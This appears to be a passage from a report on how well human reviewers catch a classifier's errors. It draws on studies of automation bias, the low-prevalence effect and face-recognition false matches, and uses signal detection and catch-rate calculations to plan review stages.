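*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline, which is how well readers perform without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

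| Error by the AI tool | Readers right without AI (median) | Readers right with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 71% | 39% |
| False alarm | 21% | 39% |

Readers using the tool caught 39% of its misses and 39% of its false alarms, but the tool had opposite effects on their accuracy in the two cases. When it failed to flag a cancer, readers missed almost half of the cancers they would have detected alone. When it flagged a healthy breast, they did better than they had alone, though still badly.

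A likely reason for the difference is that readers can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked area, but to catch a miss they have to search the whole image as carefully as if the tool weren't there. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. On the cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". In a separate eye-tracking study, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast.

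However, the change in gaze amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too small to have halved detection on its own. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The rise in specificity on false alarms also needs more explanation, because easily dismissed marks shouldn't make readers better than they were alone. The tool displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many of its false alarms may have had scores low enough to reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case on which the tool displayed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that case when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool.

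Readers may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round. They recalled 39% of the missed cancers, down from 71%, and 61% of the false alarms, down from 79%. A stricter criterion would lower both rates. Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, and no group read twice without it, so the design can't rule out an effect of repetition. But the eye movements changed only where the tool was wrong, which is some evidence that its output caused the changes.

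False alarms can mislead reviewers who lack the experience to check them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans for aneurysms, with and without an AI tool that raised false alarms on some of them. Of the scans the tool wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions.

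Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied a setup closer to an actual review stage in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists examined mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after seeing the marks left by a first reader, which was either an AI tool or another radiologist. The reviewer could accept, dismiss or add marks, and made the final decision.

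The first reader was wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings, each of a single breast. The reviewers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 misses (38%). These counts combine errors by the AI and by human first readers, and the reviewers did no unaided reading for comparison. With only 52 misses, the true catch rate for misses could be from about 25% to 52%. Still, the figures are similar to the 39% that Taib and colleagues found for both kinds of error.

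### A system that gets worse

A classifier that has worked well for months can also start to fail. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice this and correct for it. Their 48 participants classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. To make participants believe the AI was good, the researchers told them in the instructions that it had been 96% accurate in testing. Its recommendations were actually right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

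In the last block, there were two possible answers and the recommendation was always wrong, so participants were right exactly when they rejected it. Their accuracy in that block, 58%, is therefore the catch rate. Random guessing would have produced 50%. Participants told the sounds apart more accurately when they judged alone, but the recommendations lowered their accuracy towards chance.

Half of the participants answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. This is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, because it makes people think about the case for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block this group caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

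The experiment doesn't establish that judging first is harmful, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. But the experiment also doesn't support relying on judging first to fix an inadequate review stage.

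The participants seem to have gone wrong by doubting themselves more than the system when it repeatedly disagreed with them. Their accuracy before they saw the recommendation did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in those first answers did. Their trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 reported noticing a decline. The participants had just seen ten wrong recommendations in a row and had overruled more than half of them. So a reviewer can catch individual errors without realising that the classifier has failed, and a hospital shouldn't count on its reviewers to report a failure. According to Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly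 test its AI on a separate set of its own cases, because experienced readers may overlook a change after a software update.

Only 23% of participants were experienced physicians, and 37.5% were final-year medical students, although experience made no detectable difference to the results. The last block also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong, which makes it harder to say what caused the final drop. The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, because it was also present when participants gave their first answers, and those did not get significantly worse.

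Other experiments have found smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also recorded people's answers before and after they saw an AI's output, this time on X-ray examinations. Wrong output lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

### Correcting a classification from its results

Reviewers might catch more errors over time if they could see what happened to the patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with a classifier whose labels were meaningless. Physicians recruited online decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

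In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
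|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the labels and still trusted them after 60 patients. The researchers measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and their view of this system's reliability in the first experiment, and neither made a significant difference to how often they treated patients. In a real hospital, many patients who needed a useful drug would not get it because of the first experiment's error.

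The design made the mistake hard to discover, however, because it gave physicians who initially believed the labels only weak evidence against them. On average, a physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three or so left untreated provided very little evidence about what happens without the drug. The physician could also compare recoveries among the treated patients in the two groups, but with about 27 in one and 17 in the other, a gap of 14 percentage points would not be unusual even though the true rates were equal.

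In real review stages, a reviewer who acts on the classifier's output rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the classifier and the reviewer both clear a scan that shows a bleed, nobody learns of the mistake until the patient gets worse, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

The experiment doesn't produce a catch rate, because no individual label was right or wrong. Vinas and colleagues also advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The physicians had no history, symptoms or test results to compare with the label, and no indication of whether anyone had validated the classifier.

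### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Training reviewers to expect mistakes is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the model's unmodified recommendations and gave the other group recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

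Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations that included errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second. After adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians given the flawed set made the right first choice on only about 62% of the altered ones, or 54% using the adjusted difference. This is a rough estimate of the catch rate, and a generous one. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians counted as catching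 an error may never have read it.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it, as Sánchez (2026) notes in the evidence review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trial does show that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It also had no group without recommendations, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

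### Is it the machine or the wrong information?

Qazi and colleagues call the effect automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. The physicians might have done just as badly if a respected colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving physicians the same wrong advice and telling a random half that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a senior colleague. If physicians accept more errors from the AI, they are biased towards machines. If they accept the same number from both, they rely too much on advice in general. A third group with no advice would show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes anyway. Qazi and colleagues had neither a senior-colleague group nor a no-advice group.

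In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI. Among both the radiologists and the other physicians, however, wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount regardless of the label.

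In that experiment, 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. The remaining 44% must have caught one of the two, which makes the overall catch rate about 50%. For the other physicians, it was about 38%. The radiologists' results are close to what we would expect if they all had the same 50% chance of catching each error, in which case about 25% would catch both and 25% neither. The results therefore aren't evidence that some radiologists are consistently careful and others gullible, and two errors per radiologist are too few to identify a bad reviewer.

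Sossavi and colleagues also varied whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist. The odds of reviewers correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, the opposite of automation bias, mainly because reviewers were quick to dismiss the AI's false alarms. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the tool produced many false alarms and the reviewers had seen a summary of its performance and common failures.

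*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the best example to follow for the group with no advice. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, the AI's suggestions appeared on the screen. In the others, the AI ran in the background and the physician never saw them. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 56% of cases if they could see its suggestion, compared with about 39% if they could not.

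More than two thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have occurred even if the suggestions had been hidden. An experiment without hidden suggestions would have attributed the whole 56% to overreliance. The exact split is uncertain because the 17-point difference was not statistically significant and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the system. Comparing shown and hidden suggestions is still the right method, and it is easy to copy because it only requires running the classifier without displaying its output.

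On balance, this evidence supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. People also follow bad advice from other people, and in some cases a person who seems to defer to the machine has made the same mistake themselves. But unlike a colleague, a classifier may provide a prediction for every case for years and nearly always be right. This could build a kind of reliance that short experiments, such as one using eight X-rays, can't test.

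The dispute over why reviewers accept wrong predictions matters less for estimating a catch rate than for choosing a remedy, because an accepted error does the same harm whatever the reason. If people are too trusting of advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem.

### Using these catch rates to plan a review stage

The table lists the experiments whose results can be used to estimate a catch rate. The rates for Gaube and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues are inferred from their published averages, as described above.

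| Experiment | Reviewers | Error | Share of output that was wrong | Right without the machine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, from least to most experienced | Wrong BI-RADS category | 30% | Not measured | 20%, 25%, 46% |
| Taib and colleagues | Breast screening readers | Missed cancer | 47% | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | Breast screening readers | False alarm | 47% | 21% | 39% |
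| Sossavi and colleagues | Radiologists | Missed cancer | 25% | Not measured | 38% |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Radiologists | False alarm | 25% | Not measured | 49% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, recommendation first | Physicians and final-year students | Wrong heart-sound label | 100% | Not measured | 65% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, own judgment first | Physicians and final-year students | Wrong heart-sound label | 100% | Above 52% | 52% |
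| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | Wrong X-ray advice | 25% | Not measured | About 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Other physicians | Wrong X-ray advice | 25% | Not measured | About 38% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians with AI training | Wrong diagnosis | 50% | Not measured | About 54% to 62% |

The numbers in this table are unsuitable for direct use in a safety case because at least a quarter of the output was wrong in every row, whereas a classifier in service might be wrong in 2% of cases. Signal detection theory suggests how much this could matter if we assume that the reviewer from the first section, who has a d′ of 1.90, sets their criterion to make as few mistakes as possible.

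| Share of predictions that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.45 | 69% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 42% |
| 2% | 2.05 | 14% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row, but catches fewer errors in the last one because errors there are so rare that a suspicious-looking prediction is usually still right. Real reviewers don't set their threshold for flagging a prediction so precisely, and they should be more suspicious where a missed error does great harm. Even so, a laboratory study in which 30% of the predictions are wrong could easily report a catch rate several times higher than reviewers would achieve in actual use.

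The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and that clinicians may therefore miss the few errors an AI makes.

The mix of cases was also unrealistic. Two thirds of the cases that Taib and colleagues used contained a cancer, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Wolfe also notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer, so reviewers may well catch fewer than 39% of the cancers that the model misses in routine screening.

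The source of the errors matters as much as their number. Taib et al. used real mistakes by a commercial tool, while Dratsch et al., Schlicker et al. and Qazi et al. wrote the wrong output themselves. An invented error can be easier to spot than a real one, because classifiers often go wrong on cases that are also difficult for people. It can also be harder to spot if the researchers deliberately made it plausible.

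Finally, no patient would have suffered from a wrong answer in any of these experiments, so some participants may have taken less care than they would at work, though others may have taken more because they knew researchers were watching. Few faced the interruptions and time pressure of a busy clinic. They also often lacked earlier scans or a full history, which might have exposed an error. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the catch rate overall. All of the participants worked or were training in medicine, so the table is an even weaker guide to people who compare faces or search luggage.

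Some results are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a literature review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often reduced performance, but experts and more confident participants were less likely to follow it.

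A designer can still use the table to choose a range of catch rates to plan for. In the earlier deferral example, a 70% catch rate reduced the error rate from 2% to 1.36%. The same formula gives an error rate of 1.48% for a 60% catch rate, 1.72% for 40% and 1.96% for 20%. At 20%, the reviewer reads about 11,000 of every 100,000 cases, and the system makes only 44 fewer errors than the classifier alone. If the catch rate is below about 16%, review increases the error rate.

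## Allowing for errors that people and models share

A tempting way to predict the result of review is to measure how often the classifier is wrong, measure how often reviewers miss errors in general, and multiply the two. If a classifier errs on 1% of cases and reviewers miss 20% of ordinary errors, this gives a residual error rate of 0.2%. But if reviewers miss half of the errors that this particular classifier makes, the rate is 0.5%, which is two and a half times as high. (Both figures leave out wrong overrides.)

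The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to miss this classifier's errors than any others. Without that assumption, the calculation is

share of cases still wrong = P(classifier is wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that this classifier made it)

The second factor has to be measured on the classifier's own errors. A rate measured on other errors can be far too low, because some cases are hard for both people and models.

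Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans are blurred and hard to read. To test its reviewers, the hospital attaches wrong labels to randomly chosen scans. The reviewers miss 65% of the wrong labels on hard scans and 15% on easy ones, or 20% overall. But the classifier's real errors are mostly on hard scans.

| | Hard scans | Easy scans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Classifier's errors | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
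| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 65% | 15% | 50% |
| Errors left after review | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's among the hard scans and among the easy ones. The two sets of mistakes are correlated overall only because the reviewers and the classifier both make more mistakes on blurred scans.

For the same reason, a second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If the second reviewer has the same miss rates as the first, about 300 errors remain, whereas multiplying 1,000 by 20% twice gives 40.

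### False matches that people also accept

Researchers can use face recognition to test directly whether people find a model's errors hard to catch. A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it calls a match, and a stricter threshold lowers this rate.

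In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that produce one false match in 1,000 comparisons, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds divide the false matches into three bands. They took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band and added three true matches, which paired photographs of the same person from different days.

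The researchers then showed 801 volunteers the 12 pairs from one of the algorithms. The volunteers had no training in comparing faces and no time limit. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different". The volunteers never saw the algorithm's score or decision, so trust in the algorithm can't explain their mistakes.

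| Band, by the algorithm's false match rate | False matches accepted | False matches caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 90% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle band's percentages follow from its d′ and c. In this study, d′ measures how well people told true matches from false ones, and a positive c means that they leaned towards "different people", and so towards rejecting the match. (In the first section's example, a positive c meant leaning towards accepting the prediction.)

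People had the most trouble telling apart the pairs that the algorithms rated most similar, so people and algorithms do share errors. Most of the decline in d′ was in the strictest band, and the confidence intervals for the other two bands overlap.

People and algorithms often make different errors, though. Untrained volunteers caught almost four fifths of the false matches even in the strictest band. But they recognised only 67% of the true matches, all of which the algorithms had scored higher than any false match. As reviewers, they would have wrongly overturned a third of the algorithms' correct matches.

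That third is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose true matches with relatively low scores. Three quarters of the pairs were false matches, and Edakoth and colleagues note that this may have biased people towards answering "different". That bias would also have raised the catch rate.

A standard test of face matching would have been a misleading guide to how well people catch these errors. On the short versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, which use pairs selected through expert review and novices' ratings, people have a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75. That is close to the result for the middle band and well above the 1.24 for the strictest. An employer who hired reviewers based on such a test would know that they could compare faces, but not how many false matches they would catch from an algorithm set to a strict threshold.

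### Stricter thresholds still leave fewer false matches

At the highest threshold in this study, the catch rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and the share of false matches accepted more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. The share accepted is the figure to use for predicting the residual error rate. Edakoth and colleagues write at one point that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at this threshold, which is incorrect.

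With a stricter threshold, reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches, but the algorithm produces far fewer of them, so the system as a whole does not get worse. The table applies the study's rates to ten million comparisons between different people.

| Threshold allows one false match in | False matches by the algorithm | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 | About 890 |
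| 10,000 comparisons | 1,000 | About 120 |
| 100,000 comparisons | 100 | About 30 |

Of the 10,000 false matches at the loosest threshold, 9,000 fall in the loosest band, 900 in the middle band, 90 in the strictest band and 10 above it. The study had no pairs from above the strictest band, so the table counts all ten as accepted by reviewers. On that assumption, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts the algorithm's false matches a hundredfold and the number left after review about thirtyfold.

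These totals are approximate. The volunteers saw only the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so the study's rates may overstate how often people would accept the rest. The thresholds come from a single set of good photographs, and poorer images would change how well both the algorithms and the reviewers perform. The table omits true matches that a stricter threshold rejects, although each algorithm missed at most 1% of true matches at every threshold in the study.

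A large database can cancel out the benefit of a strict threshold. Comparing one face with 100,000 others at a rate of one false match in 100,000 produces about one false match per search, even if the person isn't in the database. If reviewers accept 21% of these, they identify the wrong person in nearly one search in five. Police use such searches, and some false matches have led to wrongful arrests. A larger database is also more likely to contain someone who looks extremely similar, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on such pairs.

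### People miss more errors when errors are rare

As a classifier improves, its errors also become rarer, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it became a major research topic after Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published *Rare items often missed in visual searches* in 2005. In experiments on the effect, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how often one is present. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

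Participants in these experiments look for a rare target, while people reviewing a classifier's output look for its rare errors. In two common kinds of review, the error is also a rare target. A reviewer of scans the classifier has cleared is looking for the rare scan with a bleed, and a reviewer of face matches is looking for the rare pair that shows two different people.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with one in which they appeared 40% to 60% of the time. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations on average. d′ did not change reliably, so people could generally still tell targets from non-targets, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target. The signal detection example in the previous section assumed the same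 pattern, and its catch rate fell from 69% to 14% as wrong predictions fell from 30% of cases to 2%.

The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. The researchers also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications left out necessary data.

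Extremely rare targets may be even harder to find. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some rare items may have been harder to see, and the players weren't professional screeners. Still, reviewers could similarly miss an unusual kind of error, even if the classifier often makes more ordinary ones.

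Rarity could also make the face-comparison results much worse. Most of the matches that a reviewer sees at work might be true, whereas the volunteers saw three false matches for every true one. Suppose reviewers become more willing to accept matches until they recognise 95% of the true ones, and that their d′ stays the same. In the strictest band,

z(share of false matches accepted) = z(0.95) − 1.24 = 0.405

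which means that they accept 66% of the false matches and catch only 34%. In the loosest band, they catch 57%. This is a calculation from the study's d′ and not something that anyone observed, but it shows how much of the 79% catch rate depended on people's readiness to answer "different".

### Evidence from professionals

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe provide the best evidence from ordinary working conditions in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

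| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of these cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancer.

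The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They probably couldn't have made half of the clinic's patients appear to have cancer without anyone noticing.

A change of criterion does not fully explain the figures either, because they imply a d′ of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. If d′ had stayed at 1.79 and only the criterion had changed, lowering false alarms from 27% to 20%, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, the rest of the difference could be due to chance. Something else about clinical work, such as interruptions, could also have made the cancers harder to find.

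People who check identity documents show a similar effect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) had people compare 100 faces with identity cards or passports, and varied the share of mismatches from 10% to 90%. Participants missed more mismatches when these were rare. The largest experiments included bar staff and access-security workers, such as police officers and border guards, who showed the same pattern as everyone else, regardless of their training or length of experience.

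In these experiments, d′ was also lower when mismatches were rare than when they made up half of the pairs, unlike the average in the meta-analysis. A designer therefore can't assume that telling reviewers to be more suspicious will recover the detections lost when mismatches are rare.

### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite

Rarity doesn't always make people measurably worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which changing the share of abnormal cases did not change how well readers told the two apart. But when Gur's team later reanalysed the data, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

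In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest images twice. Half of the images were abnormal, but the researchers told some groups to expect more or fewer. The radiologists looked longer when they expected more abnormal images, but their accuracy did not measurably change. This is limited evidence against the effect because no group expected fewer than nine abnormal images out of 30, so the study did not test what happens when readers expect abnormalities to be rare. The analysis also measured discrimination across all criteria, so it could have missed a change in the radiologists' willingness to call an image abnormal.

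*Hip fracture or not* found that when fractures were rare, specialists became less willing to report one, but medical practitioners from other fields, such as dentists and paediatricians, became more willing.

Feedback may explain some of these differences. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people were told after every case whether they had been right. People learn from this feedback that targets are rare, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead gradually widened what they counted as a target. In one series of experiments on matching unfamiliar faces, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

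Most reviewers aren't told immediately whether they judged each case correctly, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how many errors reviewers will miss. But reviewers can also learn in other ways that errors are rare. The mammographers in the hospital study knew that few of their patients had cancer, and a reviewer could read in a vendor's brochure that a classifier is 99% accurate. Planting errors in a reviewer's work is one possible remedy, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a version of it.

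### Rarity is different from fatigue and trust

People often blame tiredness when a reviewer misses a rare error. In 1940s experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance dropped after half an hour. If fatigue were the main problem in a review stage, regular breaks would help.

Breaks may do little to improve the accuracy of professionals who work at their own pace. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. Sensitivity did not fall as the experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

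In a Norwegian study of about 610,000 women, the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the Norwegian result might have other causes, such as radiologists putting difficult cases aside for later. They think that readers in both countries becoming less willing to recall women as a session goes on could explain both studies' results.

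In the English study, cancer was rare from the first case of a session to the last, so the study does not measure how many more cancers the experts would have found if cancer had been common. It does show that reviewers can have no measurable fatigue and still face the problem of rarity. Mammographers can look for as long as they like and choose their own breaks, so the result may not carry over to a guard watching live video, where a threat can disappear before the guard looks again.

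The low-prevalence effect also differs from automation bias, because it occurs even when there is no machine to trust. The document checkers saw only a face and an identity card. The two are harder to separate in a working review stage, since a classifier that is seldom wrong makes errors rare and also gives people a good reason to trust it. An experiment could separate them by hiding the classifier's predictions from half of the reviewers, and making errors common for half of each group and rare for the other half.

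### Choosing a classifier whose errors people can catch

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can leave different numbers of errors after review. The four face recognition algorithms had comparable accuracy, but reviewers accepted more false matches from some than from others. The table shows the acceptance rates implied by the published d′ and c for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
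|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

In the strictest band, replacing algorithm C with algorithm D would leave over 40% fewer false matches after review, with no change in the algorithm's own error rate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on facial features more like those people use. If so, people would more easily spot the mistakes of an algorithm that relies on other features. The researchers did not test this explanation.

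About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but the ranking of the four algorithms is much less certain than that suggests, because each percentage in the table comes from only three pairs of faces. If algorithm C happened to produce one pair of near doubles that 60% of people accepted, and 14% accepted each of its other two pairs, its average would be 29%. Another three pairs from each algorithm might change the order. The study is a good reason to test how well people catch a classifier's errors, but it has too few pairs to be a good basis for choosing between these four products.

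When a buyer compares classifiers, the useful figure is each one's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that reviewers miss. If one classifier errs on 1% of cases and reviewers miss half of its errors, 0.5% of cases are still wrong after review, again leaving out wrong overrides. If another errs on 1.2% and reviewers miss a quarter, only 0.3% are still wrong, so the less accurate classifier is the better choice. But a third classifier that errs on only 0.1% of cases is better than both, even if reviewers catch none of its errors. How easily people catch errors should decide between classifiers of similar accuracy, but should rarely count against one that is far more accurate.

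To measure how many of each candidate model's errors reviewers catch, a buyer can run all the candidates on the same cases with known answers, then give reviewers each model's real errors mixed with correct predictions. The reviewers should have the same training and time as the people who will do the job. Some should judge the cases without seeing the predictions, to measure how often they make the same errors as the model. Others should see the screen they would use at work, to measure how many errors they catch when the predictions can influence them.

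The test needs many different errors, and having more people judge the same few is no substitute. With 100 errors from each of two candidate classifiers, and each error judged once, a difference as large as 29% versus 17% would only just be statistically significant. A very accurate classifier may make 100 errors only after classifying hundreds of thousands of cases. Errors will also be much more common in any test of reasonable length than in service, so the test is better for ranking similar classifiers than for predicting how many errors reviewers will catch in service.

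## Checking that review does not undo correct predictions

The break-even point for review, given earlier, can also be written as a ratio. If e is the classifier's error rate, k the catch rate and w the wrong override rate, review reduces the number of errors only if

k / w > (1 − e) / e

If the classifier is wrong 2% of the time, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 49 times the wrong override rate. A reviewer who catches half of the errors can therefore overturn only about 1% of the correct predictions before review adds more errors than it removes. The physicians who classified heart sounds failed this test when the AI was 90% reliable.

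To check that review fixes more errors than it introduces, a designer needs to follow up only the predictions that reviewers changed, because the others would have been the same without review. Suppose reviewers change 100 of 10,000 predictions, and 60 of the changes are right and 40 are wrong. Review has then removed 20 errors on balance. This isn't quite convincing evidence that review helps, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if each change were equally likely to be right or wrong.

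It is hard to find out which changes were right, because when a reviewer overrules an alarm, the patient usually goes home without further tests. A wrong override is discovered only if the disease later becomes apparent. A hospital that audits only its biopsies will therefore find the false alarms that its reviewers let through but miss the correct alarms they dismissed.

### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

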